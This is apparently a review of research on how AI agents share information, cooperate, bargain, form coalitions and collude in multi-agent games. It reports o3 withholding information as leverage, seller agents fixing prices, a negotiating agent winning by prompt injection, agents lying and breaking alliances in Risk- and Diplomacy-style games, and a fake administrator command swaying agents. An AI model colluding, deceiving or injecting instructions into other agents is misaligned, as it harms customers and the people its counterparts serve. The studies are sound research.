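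The eight models completed between 6 and 79 per cent as many. A low score could mean that the agents were bad at asking and submitting, or that they didn't send what others needed. To find out which, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece, and the agents had to decide whether to send it. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. A model that does well in the second version but badly in the first can ask and submit but is not sharing.

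The table shows each model's output as a percentage of perfect play, then the percentage change in output from each of three fixes in the normal game.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Sending automated | Explicit steps | Payment for sending | Others' results hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | +6 | −5 | −15 |
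| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | +25 | +20 | +29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | +78 | +47 | +26 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | +99 | +75 | +49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | +21 | +10 | +4 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | +83 | +191 | +22 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | +64 | +20 | +114 |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of withholding. It reached 95 per cent when software did the sending and 15 per cent when sending was up to the agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but asked and submitted poorly. The agents' private reasoning is consistent with these results. About 39 per cent of o3's recorded thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and trading gained it nothing. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such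 text may rationalise a choice rather than cause it.

The method works less well for o3-mini. In the normal game its agents answered 95 per cent of requests, but automating the requests cut their output from 50 per cent of perfect play to 17 per cent. Output should not have fallen if automation only removed an obstacle, so the automatic requests evidently changed how the agents behaved as senders. The 17 per cent score is therefore a poor measure of how willing they were to share in the normal game.

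Yadav and colleagues tested three fixes: spelling out the best policy as explicit steps, paying agents a bonus worth 10 per cent of a task for each piece of information they sent, and hiding other agents' earnings, public messages and the agents' own earlier thoughts. They conclude that explicit steps help models that can't do the work, and that payment helps models that won't share. The results for o3 support the claim about payment, as its output almost tripled, though only to about half of perfect play. But GPT-5-mini, which also withheld information, gained most from explicit steps. GPT-4.1-mini, which was weak at everything, gained most when information was hidden. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when it couldn't see the others' progress. A designer would have to test each fix on the model in question.

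More capable models were not reliably more helpful. For example, o3-mini was more helpful than the more capable o3. Across all eight models, general capability and output were almost uncorrelated, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

In a social dilemma, a player who helps others gives up some of their own payoff. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four such games and instructed each agent to maximise its own points. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The other games were a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player can invest and the other can keep the proceeds, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and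 the player who names the lower price earns a bonus.

With nothing added to the games, the newer models almost always defected. This isn't evidence of a selfish disposition, because defecting was the best way to follow the instruction. It does make the games a fair test of mechanisms meant to make cooperation pay. Tewolde and colleagues compared four:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and they can see what happened in the last three rounds.
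- Under reputation, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record.
- Under mediation, players can let a third party choose for them. The mediator might cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone.
- Under contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The agents themselves proposed and voted on the terms of mediation and contracts. For example, a contract might require any defector in the prisoner's dilemma to pay the other player 2 points. Whatever the other player does, a player then gets 2 points by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so cooperation is the better choice.

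The average payoff was 7 with no mechanism to encourage cooperation, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates. Contracts raised it to 80, mediation to 70 and repetition to 59. Reputation raised it to 32 when agents saw only their partner's record, and to 23 when they also saw the records of their partner's earlier partners. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good record brought an agent little benefit.

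Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms, provided that further rounds are likely enough where the mechanism depends on them. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium. Since all the mechanisms allow cooperation, the large differences in payoff reflect how well the models used each one.

The researchers also simulated a population in which users keep switching to whichever model scores best. The average payoff rose to 99 or more under repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to 2 with no mechanism. It rose partly because weak players disappeared, such as GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was clearly best. The result is especially encouraging for repetition, which needs no outside enforcement. Under contracts and mediation, the game's software carried out every payment and every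 mediator's plan, whereas agents in the real world would need escrow or something like it. Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56, partly because it could be too generous to models that still defected.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could talk to each other. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply cut their scores. Anthropic published no figures, so the game is better read as an illustration than a measurement. Anthropic's overloaded job queue had the same cause. One agent trying to get ahead would have done little damage, but they all tried the same thing.

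Agents with nearly the same model, surrounding software and context tend to act alike, even when they have countless options. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. Several agents in a fiction workshop, given no guidance on subject, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". This similarity helps when agents need to make matching choices, but it is a problem when they need to choose differently, and it makes it easier for sellers to keep prices high together.

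*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) shows how agents with a better model can lose their advantage by tending to make the same choice. In its game, 11 agents each pick a side, and those on the less crowded side win. If weak agents choose side A 60 per cent of the time, and strong agents notice this and choose B 80 per cent of the time, a single strong agent will usually win. But each strong agent shifts the expected balance towards B three times as much as each weak agent shifts it towards A (80 minus 20, compared with 60 minus 40). Once strong agents make up more than a quarter of a large group, B becomes the crowded side and they start to lose.

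Chong and colleagues then played the game with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One Pro agent among ten Flash-Lite agents had a small advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the weaker agents. Giving each agent a private random number, which it could have used to vary its choices, did not restore the advantage, because the agents rarely based their choices on the number. This was a small pilot with a single pair of models. A control rule that ignored the crowd produced the same reversal, so the stronger agents may not have been outguessing the crowd, and shared habits may be enough to explain the result. Chong and colleagues also cite two-player tests that rewarded players for choosing differently, in which copies of a model made the same choice 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people.

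Shared errors also make it less useful to ask several agents the same question. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. A group of n agents whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten of these agents are equivalent to about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 68 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70 per cent of the time.

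Mixing models helps, but different models still make many of the same errors. The correlation between their errors was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Companies also have a practical reason to run copies of one model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that using a variety of models takes more resources and is less convenient than maintaining a single standard system.

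### Too much trust and too little

Agents that share information have to judge what to believe. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts sent it reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The listener wasn't warned that any scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report. As that rate rose, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Newer models generally did better. The scouts followed fixed scripts, so the test didn't measure how well models handle a liar that adapts.

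Anthropic tested groups of four agents on what psychologists call a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone holds favour the wrong option and the group needs its members' private facts to choose correctly. Only the groups running Mythos 5 usually did so. A group can fail because an agent never mentions its private fact, or because it mentions the fact and then gives way to the apparent consensus. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found similar failures in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* and built 65 such tasks to study them. People have the same difficulty. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that human groups spent far more time on facts everyone knew than on those only one member knew.

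Training agents to be more sceptical would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. Suppose only Tomas's agent reports that the cluster will be down on Friday. If Ruth's agent gives little weight to unconfirmed reports, it is less likely to act on a false alarm, but it will also ignore a true warning that only Tomas's agent could give. Making it more trusting would make it more likely to heed the true warning, but also more likely to act on a false one.

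A better listener would treat a lying scout differently from an agent with a decisive private fact. The lying scout contradicts what other scouts have seen, whereas the private fact may contradict only the conclusion the others have drawn. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other. Anthropic argues that people handle this problem partly through institutions. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and a reputation gives people something to lose by lying. Agents mostly lack such institutions, and the poor results with reputation in CoopEval suggest that a record is not enough if agents don't know how to use it.

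### How far results from games carry over

Small changes in how a game is presented can affect behaviour as much as its payoffs do. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites experiments in which changing the wording of a game affected behaviour as strongly as switching to a different model. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of their prompt and found little variation in the most advanced models. Many studies, however, report results for only one version.

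Another problem with famous games is that models have been trained on text about them. Tewolde and colleagues found that models performed best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that one reason may be how often it appears in training data. An agent that recognises the game and recalls the textbook answer may do worse when the same incentives arise in an ordinary email exchange.

Repeating a run many times doesn't fully solve the problem of small samples either. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that more capable models tend to behave more deterministically, so a hundred runs of one model may amount to asking one subject a hundred times rather than asking a hundred people with different histories.

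Comparisons with people are also less precise than they look. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compared language models with human players, but could rarely extract the size of the difference. The direction of the difference also varied. Models cooperated more than people in some social dilemmas, but did worse in a game where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends using such experiments alongside research on people, to test intuitions and generate hypotheses.

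Results can also become outdated quickly. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated about half the time in three of CoopEval's four unmodified games. The newer models almost never cooperated, so a study that used only GPT-4o would have misled readers about the agents that replaced it.

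## Bargaining and trade between AI agents

In most laboratory games, agents choose from a short list of moves. An agent that haggles has to think up offers, work out what the other side wants and decide when to give up. If it gets a good price, the model may be good at bargaining, or its owner may have written good instructions. The other agent may also have given in too easily, since developers train language models to be helpful and agreeable.

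### Creating value and claiming it

In the earlier example, the seller's item costs 60 and the buyer values it at 100. The Nash bargaining solution is a price of 80, at which each side gains 20. Suppose the two can also negotiate the delivery date, and delivery this week is worth an extra 30 to the buyer and costs the seller an extra 10. Agreeing to deliver this week raises their total gain from 40 to 60, which negotiation researchers call creating value.

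The price determines how much of that value each side gets. At 100 each side gains 30, while at 110 the seller gains 40 and the buyer 20. The seller would refuse fast delivery at the old price of 80, because its gain would fall to 10. The seller therefore has to concede on delivery and the buyer on price, an exchange negotiators call logrolling. Logrolling is impossible if price is the only issue, because one side then gains exactly what the other loses.

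An agent can also demand too much. Suppose a seller will accept any price above 70. An agent that holds out for 110 and closes half its deals gains 20 on average, while one that settles for 100 every time gains 30.

### A competition between prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote prompts, the instructions that their agents followed. They practised on the sale of a used lamp, and the organisers then tested their agents on the sale of a used table, a scenario the participants had not seen. The participants then spent five days revising their prompts for the final round, in which the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Each agent faced every other agent twice. Across all rounds, 451 agents took part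 in 180,098 negotiations.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and understanding, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own interests. A prompt can score high on both, as "Therapist 2.0" did with 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions were to build rapport above all else, but also to use what the agent learned to get as much as possible out of the deal.

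The table shows the estimated effect of raising each score from 0 to 100 in the negotiations over several issues. A typical deal in these negotiations was worth about 4,300 points in total.

| Outcome | Warmth | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | from 57% to 73% | no clear effect |
| Total value, all negotiations | +547 | no clear effect |
| Total value, completed deals only | no clear effect | −11 |
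| Agent's own points, all negotiations | +259 | no clear effect |
| Agent's own points, completed deals only | −61 | +41 |

Warm agents did better overall than cold agents because they reached deals more often, although they earned slightly less from each deal they closed. The total value of a completed deal typically varied by only about 2 per cent, so agents created more value mainly by closing more deals rather than by finding better ones.

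Dominant agents earned slightly more from the deals they closed. They also had longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal. In the price-only negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues report that both warmth and dominance helped agents claim value, but the estimates in an appendix table are too imprecise to rule out that either trait had no effect.

Axelrod also found that "nice" strategies did well, but his players met repeatedly and could reward each other's cooperation. The negotiations in this competition were one-off, so any benefit from warmth had to come within a single conversation. Warm agents asked more questions, gave thanks more often and used more positive language, all of which were associated with reaching a deal. Other agents routinely walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an agent instructed to win by ruthless tactics, according to MIT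 Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

Participants could change only the prompt, so the competition is mainly evidence about prompts. It doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, because nobody assigned warmth at random. The agent in one entry, "Loser", was instructed to be the worst negotiator possible and scored 0 for both warmth and dominance, so at least one cold agent had a prompt that was bad for other reasons. Warmth and dominance are also poor predictors of how any single negotiation will end, together explaining less than 1 per cent of the variation in outcomes between individual negotiations.

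The agents' default agreeableness may still have contributed, because a model trained to be polite may respond unusually well to politeness. But nearly a third of the negotiations ended without a deal, so the agents didn't accept everything. Agents also rated how satisfied they were with the other side, and warm agents got better ratings. In a separate check, such ratings correlated with people's own at 0.58, so they are only a rough substitute for asking people.

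Some of the most successful tactics would make little sense against a person. The agent "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, which means slipping in text that another agent mistakes for a legitimate instruction. It asked its opponent to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that it wouldn't see the answers. When the opponent later offered less than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?", a question the negotiation author Chris Voss recommends.

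Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for opponent satisfaction. It succeeded more because its opponents were easily fooled than because it bargained well.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", followed instructions to prepare before each of its nearly 400 negotiations by working out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a similar method for the agent that earned the most points in negotiations with several issues. That agent was also instructed to hide this reasoning from its opponents, who still gave it the second-highest satisfaction rating of any agent. Negotiation textbooks have long recommended such preparation, and an agent instructed to do it can prepare every time without getting tired.

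### When one side has a better model

Researchers at Yale University ran 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to study which bargain best, a question that a competition between prompts can't answer. Yale's summary of the work did not name the models or say which did best, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). *PieArena* (2026), by researchers at Yale and elsewhere, tests models on cases from MBA negotiation courses. Several of the models matched or beat top business-school students, so being trained to be agreeable does not necessarily make a model a weak bargainer.

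Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much a better model benefits its owner in trades of real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend in a marketplace on Slack. The agents advertised items, haggled and closed deals without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

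To compare models, Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, including the one whose deals were honoured, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random and kept each person's instructions the same, it could separate the effect of the model from that of the instructions.

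People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. These comparisons are good evidence that Opus was better at claiming value.

Part of that skill may lie in choosing the opening price. When Opus agents represented both sides in the bike sale, the seller suggested $75, the buyer offered $55, and they settled halfway, on $65. If agents tend to split the difference, a seller gains by asking for more, even without better arguments. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several agents bid, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35.

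The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. These people had seen the results of all four runs, but not which model had represented them. An ordinary owner would see only one result and have even less information to judge by.

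Telling agents to bargain aggressively made little difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the instructions had no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices, and they did not help buyers either.

The negotiation competition's findings are compatible with this result. Its participants spent days refining their prompts, whereas Anthropic's employees gave their preferences in an interview of less than ten minutes. The competition also had far more negotiations, so it could detect smaller effects. Together, the two studies suggest that a carefully prepared prompt can help, but asking an agent to be tough may not.

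Owners also want more than higher prices. One agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The purchase can't have created much value for him, however well the agent bargained. The agents had little information about their owners and couldn't ask for more once trading began.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this problem in a more controlled market, where employees in six offices traded books they wanted to give away. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its owner 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their owners, not because they traded badly. When it repeated the trading with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions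 did.

### Choosing among offers

A buyer's agent also has to decide whom to deal with. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold for competing businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

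An agent that accepts the first reasonable offer cannot use a rival offer as leverage, however well it haggles. If most buyers' agents behave this way, sellers gain more by answering quickly than by charging less. Software that collects several offers before showing them to the agent might remove the advantage of answering first, without any change to the model.

### Sellers that stop competing

In the standard model of price competition, named after the economist Joseph Bertrand, several sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for an item, charge 15 and share 30 customers equally. Each makes a profit of 50. A seller that cuts its price to 14 wins all 30 customers and makes 120, so the others have a reason to cut their prices further. If the sellers set prices only once, this incentive to undercut pushes the price down to about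 10.

When sellers compete repeatedly, they can keep prices high without an agreement, as long as each expects the others to match any price cut. If the other two sellers match the price of 14 in the next round, the seller that cut its price makes only 40 per round from then on, 10 less than before. After seven such rounds it has lost the 70 it gained. If the others can match the price before any customers buy, it gains nothing even at first.

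Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game where all had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

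*Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (2023), a survey of such simulations, describes an earlier experiment with two firms that had a different result. Prices approached the competitive level when the agents couldn't communicate, and moved towards the monopoly level only when they could. If newer agents can keep prices high just by watching each other's listings, banning private messages between them won't be enough to protect customers.

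Sellers that compete fully also end up charging the same price, so matching prices don't prove collusion. The test for collusion is how far the price stays above cost, but Anthropic gives no price levels for the version without communication.

It is also unclear from the game why the agents kept their prices high. They were told to maximise profit and may have worked out that a price war would hurt them, which would be a form of bargaining skill. They may also have cooperated because they are agreeable by default, or chosen the same prices because they ran on similar models. Adding a seller told to undercut the others would help distinguish these explanations. If the others kept their prices high and lost their customers, agreeableness or habit would be a more likely explanation than strategy.

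### A town where prices hardly moved

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, found that agents did not set prices quickly. They simulated the lakeside district of Pokhara, a tourist city in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 100 agents. The agents could work, shop and talk, and some could run businesses. Software tracked every rupee. The main runs used Qwen3.8-27B and covered two simulated weeks.

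The researchers compared runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy runs, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. Wages rose by only 3 per cent, which could easily be chance, so their share of revenue fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. The agents changed only about 0.3 per cent of the 3,981 prices on the town's menus, whether there were many tourists or few. In an ordinary town, some of the extra revenue would probably reach workers, or at least raise prices.

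The agents rarely tried to bargain, so this result doesn't show that they bargained badly. In a typical run they used the tool for setting prices about 18 times in 28,000 actions. Their invitations to talk also failed at least 94 per cent of the time, so they had few chances to discuss wages. Setting a price was the agents' main task in Anthropic's pricing game, but in the town it was one of 19 possible actions. Every menu in the town also started with prices, so business owners could carry on without changing them. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that this design partly explains why prices stayed the same. Prompting owners to review their prices every morning would test how much the design matters.

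Agents also spent little of the money they received directly. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held about 97 per cent of it after 13 simulated days. By two different measures they had spent 3 to 4 per cent, whereas people typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. Spending the money required no negotiation, so reluctance to haggle does not fully explain the agents' passivity.

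The ranking of agents by wealth changed slowly, so the change was clear only in longer runs. After two weeks, the ranking was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.83 in four runs of 12 weeks and to 0.75 in a single run of 26 weeks.

The choice of model also mattered more than the agents' memory. Replacing Qwen with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in nine matched pairs of runs changed every outcome the researchers measured. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any of them, although six runs per condition may be too few to detect a small effect.

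## Alliances and coalitions among several AI agents

When a buyer and a seller fail to agree, both lose the deal. With three or more parties, some can agree and leave the others out, so an agent has to choose partners as well as terms. Agents trained to be agreeable may accept alliances too readily. An agent that accepts every proposed alliance will have many nominal allies but perhaps none it can rely on. If members do things they would not otherwise have done, and gain by it, that is better evidence of a real coalition than their agreement to join.

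### Six parties and one project

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapted a role-play exercise from negotiation courses. Six agents discuss a proposed project, and a deal picks one of several options for each of several issues. This gives 720 possible deals, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Each agent has secret scores for the options and a minimum total that it should accept. A deal passes only if at least five agents reach their minimum, including the project's proposer and one other party with a veto. The proposer can therefore leave one party out, but it earns 10 bonus points if everyone accepts, as *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) explains.

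In a successful game, the proposer's offers gradually lowered its own score and raised the group's total. Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran versions with one greedy or hostile agent. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* that one such agent could sway the cooperative ones, steer the final deal or form a coalition against another party.

Sarker and colleagues extended these games by having the same agents meet 20 times and vote on every proposal. Five agents negotiate, and a deal needs four votes. One agent secretly wants the talks to fail, so the other four usually all have to vote yes. Every game has at least one deal that meets those four agents' minimums. After each game, the agents rate how much they trust each other, and they carry only these ratings into the next game.

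The agents were good at finding the saboteur, and by the fifth game they gave it their lowest rating in at least 82 per cent of assessments. Yet when they had the ratings but no advice on using them, 47 to 65 per cent of games still ended without a deal, not significantly fewer than without ratings. Some agents held out for better terms. Others voted no because they expected the saboteur to vote no and the deal to fail, although it could have passed if all the other agents had supported it.

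Instructions on how to use the ratings helped one of the two main models, Grok 4.1 Fast. Some games included one hard bargainer, an agent told to hold out for more than its minimum. In these games, Grok reached deals 36 to 45 per cent of the time with the ratings alone, depending on how it calculated trust, and 62 to 66 per cent of the time with the instructions added. With the same instructions but identical ratings for every agent, it reached deals 49 per cent of the time, so the information in the ratings mattered too. Gains were small and uncertain in games with two hard bargainers. Gemini 2.5 Flash formed more accurate ratings than Grok, but the instructions made no clear difference to its results.

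A high rate of agreement can also be a sign of poor negotiation. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in 99.5 per cent of games, but in about two-thirds of those deals an agent accepted less than its minimum. With reasoning on, it reached almost as many deals, and this happened in only 15 per cent of them.

### A board game with secret objectives

In the games above, everyone negotiates over a single shared deal. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, ICML) introduces a four-player board game, based on Risk, that gives agents more freedom to choose their allies. The map has 12 territories, ten of them grouped into four regions. Each player has a secret objective to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. Only two such pairs exist, so any two players either want exactly the same regions or have no target in common. Players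 can see only their own territories and those next to them, and have to work out who is a natural ally from what others say and how they move.

In each round, the four players take one turn each. A player starts its turn by placing at least two new troops on one of its territories. It can then attack neighbouring territories, with dice rolls determining the result, and open one private conversation of up to eight messages. It can also send up to two support troops to an opponent's territory. The sender can't use these troops itself, so it loses nothing directly by giving them away, but it strengthens a rival. No rule enforces a deal, and the only penalty for breaking one is how the other players react.

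One game shows how easily these alliances can change. Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, then allied with both Blue and Green and persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, renewed the alliance and accepted Blue's support, then betrayed Blue three turns later and won.

O'Neill and colleagues ran over 1,100 games with more than 16,000 private conversations. In 82 of the games, a student or faculty member from their university played against three agents without knowing which models the agents ran on. The researchers then replayed the same 82 starting positions with an agent in the person's seat. The "average agent" in the table is drawn from six Google, xAI and OpenAI models of varying strength, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest.

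| | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Conversations ending in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send support, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People walked away from more conversations than the average agent and gave less. They received more than five promises of support for each one they made, while the average agent made more promises than it received. People's deals were also simpler, with about 1.5 separate promises each, compared with 2.3 for the average agent.

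The gap between 56.3 and 67.6 per cent narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both figures count every deal a player took part in, whichever side accepted the offer, so a person's figure partly reflects how the agents responded. People and the average agent did not clearly differ in how often they kept promises, though Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its promises significantly more often than people did.

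Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as people did, yet it was the most accommodating of the three, so the results don't show that people won because they bargained harder. Gemini may have won by making better moves on the board or choosing its deals better. Like people, it negotiated with about 1.9 different opponents per game, compared with 1.6 for the average agent.

### Three prompts based on human play

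O'Neill and colleagues used what they had learned from people to write three short additions to an agent's instructions. They tested each addition on one agent playing against unmodified opponents, from 162 starting positions. Without any addition, the agent won 22.2 per cent of games.

Telling the agent to make ambitious demands raised the win rate to 30.9 per cent. The share of deals that closed without a counteroffer fell from 68.5 to 51.5 per cent, but about 95 per cent of conversations still ended in a deal, so the agent lost almost no deals by asking for more. Telling the agent to seek support troops also produced a win rate of 30.9 per cent and nearly doubled the support promised to it.

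The highest win rate, 32.7 per cent, came from telling the agent to use deception when necessary. This instruction was only loosely based on human play. O'Neill and colleagues chose it because people kept fewer promises than agents, but they could not measure how often people lied. They judged deception from an agent's private reasoning and had nothing similar for people. The result doesn't show that deception works better than hard bargaining, which won 30.9 per cent, because the difference is only three wins in 162 games (53 against 50).

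With the new instruction, the agent deceived its opponent in 83 per cent of conversations, up from 21 per cent, and the share of promises it kept fell from 71 to 62 per cent. Yet 94 per cent of its conversations ended in a deal, the same as before. The other agents may not have discovered the lies, since they saw only part of the map and a game lasted only about seven rounds. Even so, if an agent gets as many deals when it lies as when it doesn't, its opponents' agreement is poor evidence that they have judged it a good partner.

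### Promises in Diplomacy

The game Diplomacy gives agents more reason to build alliances and more time to do so. Each player controls a European power. A unit has a strength of 1, plus 1 for each unit that supports it (Every, *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy*, 2025), so a power often needs an ally's support to take a province. Private agreements are not binding, and all players submit their orders secretly before any units move.

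Meta's Cicero needed special training to play Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play by turning the board into text. They tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o found promises in the messages, and another checked whether the model kept them in its next set of orders. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent, with Qwen3 and Mistral Small in between.

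How often the models broke promises depended heavily on the type of promise. They broke 10 to 30 per cent of promises to stay neutral, 19 to 49 per cent of promises not to attack, and 60 to 78 per cent of promises to join an attack or support another power's units. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models make promises they can easily keep and break those that would limit them most.

A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, but to support an ally it must write a correct order that matches the ally's own move. Duffy and colleagues also report that models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so the figures combine betrayal with incompetence. The figures also cover only the next set of orders, so they don't show how long an alliance lasted.

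Some evidence shows when alliances tend to break down. The models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, who are both the most useful early allies and the most likely later rivals. All the models except Claude Opus 4 also came to rate the other powers as less friendly as they gained territory. *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You*, from Every, the media company behind a series of these games, describes OpenAI's o3 keeping up false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners. This shows that a model can sustain a deception over a long game, but Every selected this striking example and gave no figure for how often such deception happened.

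Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily agents change sides. They gave Turkey's agent one round of messages to win over the other powers, all of which considered Turkey an enemy. Lying improved another power's attitude 11 per cent of the time, while appeals to reason or fairness achieved little. A fake administrator's command was most effective, working 31 per cent of the time. All the targets ran on Mistral Small, a small model, and the test recorded only how they labelled Turkey afterwards, so a change to "neutral" did not amount to an alliance. Powers that changed the label because of a fake command had not assessed Turkey as a partner.

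### Choosing a group without talking

Guo, Wu and Yiu tested a coalition game without conversation, using six agents, two running each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current agents.

In each episode, the agents received a question and a description of their current grouping. Each then compared its group with the alternatives, and one agent could move per round. The episode ended when no agent chose to move. If it reached 30 rounds first, it ended and counted as a failure. Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes for each of six ways of forming groups.

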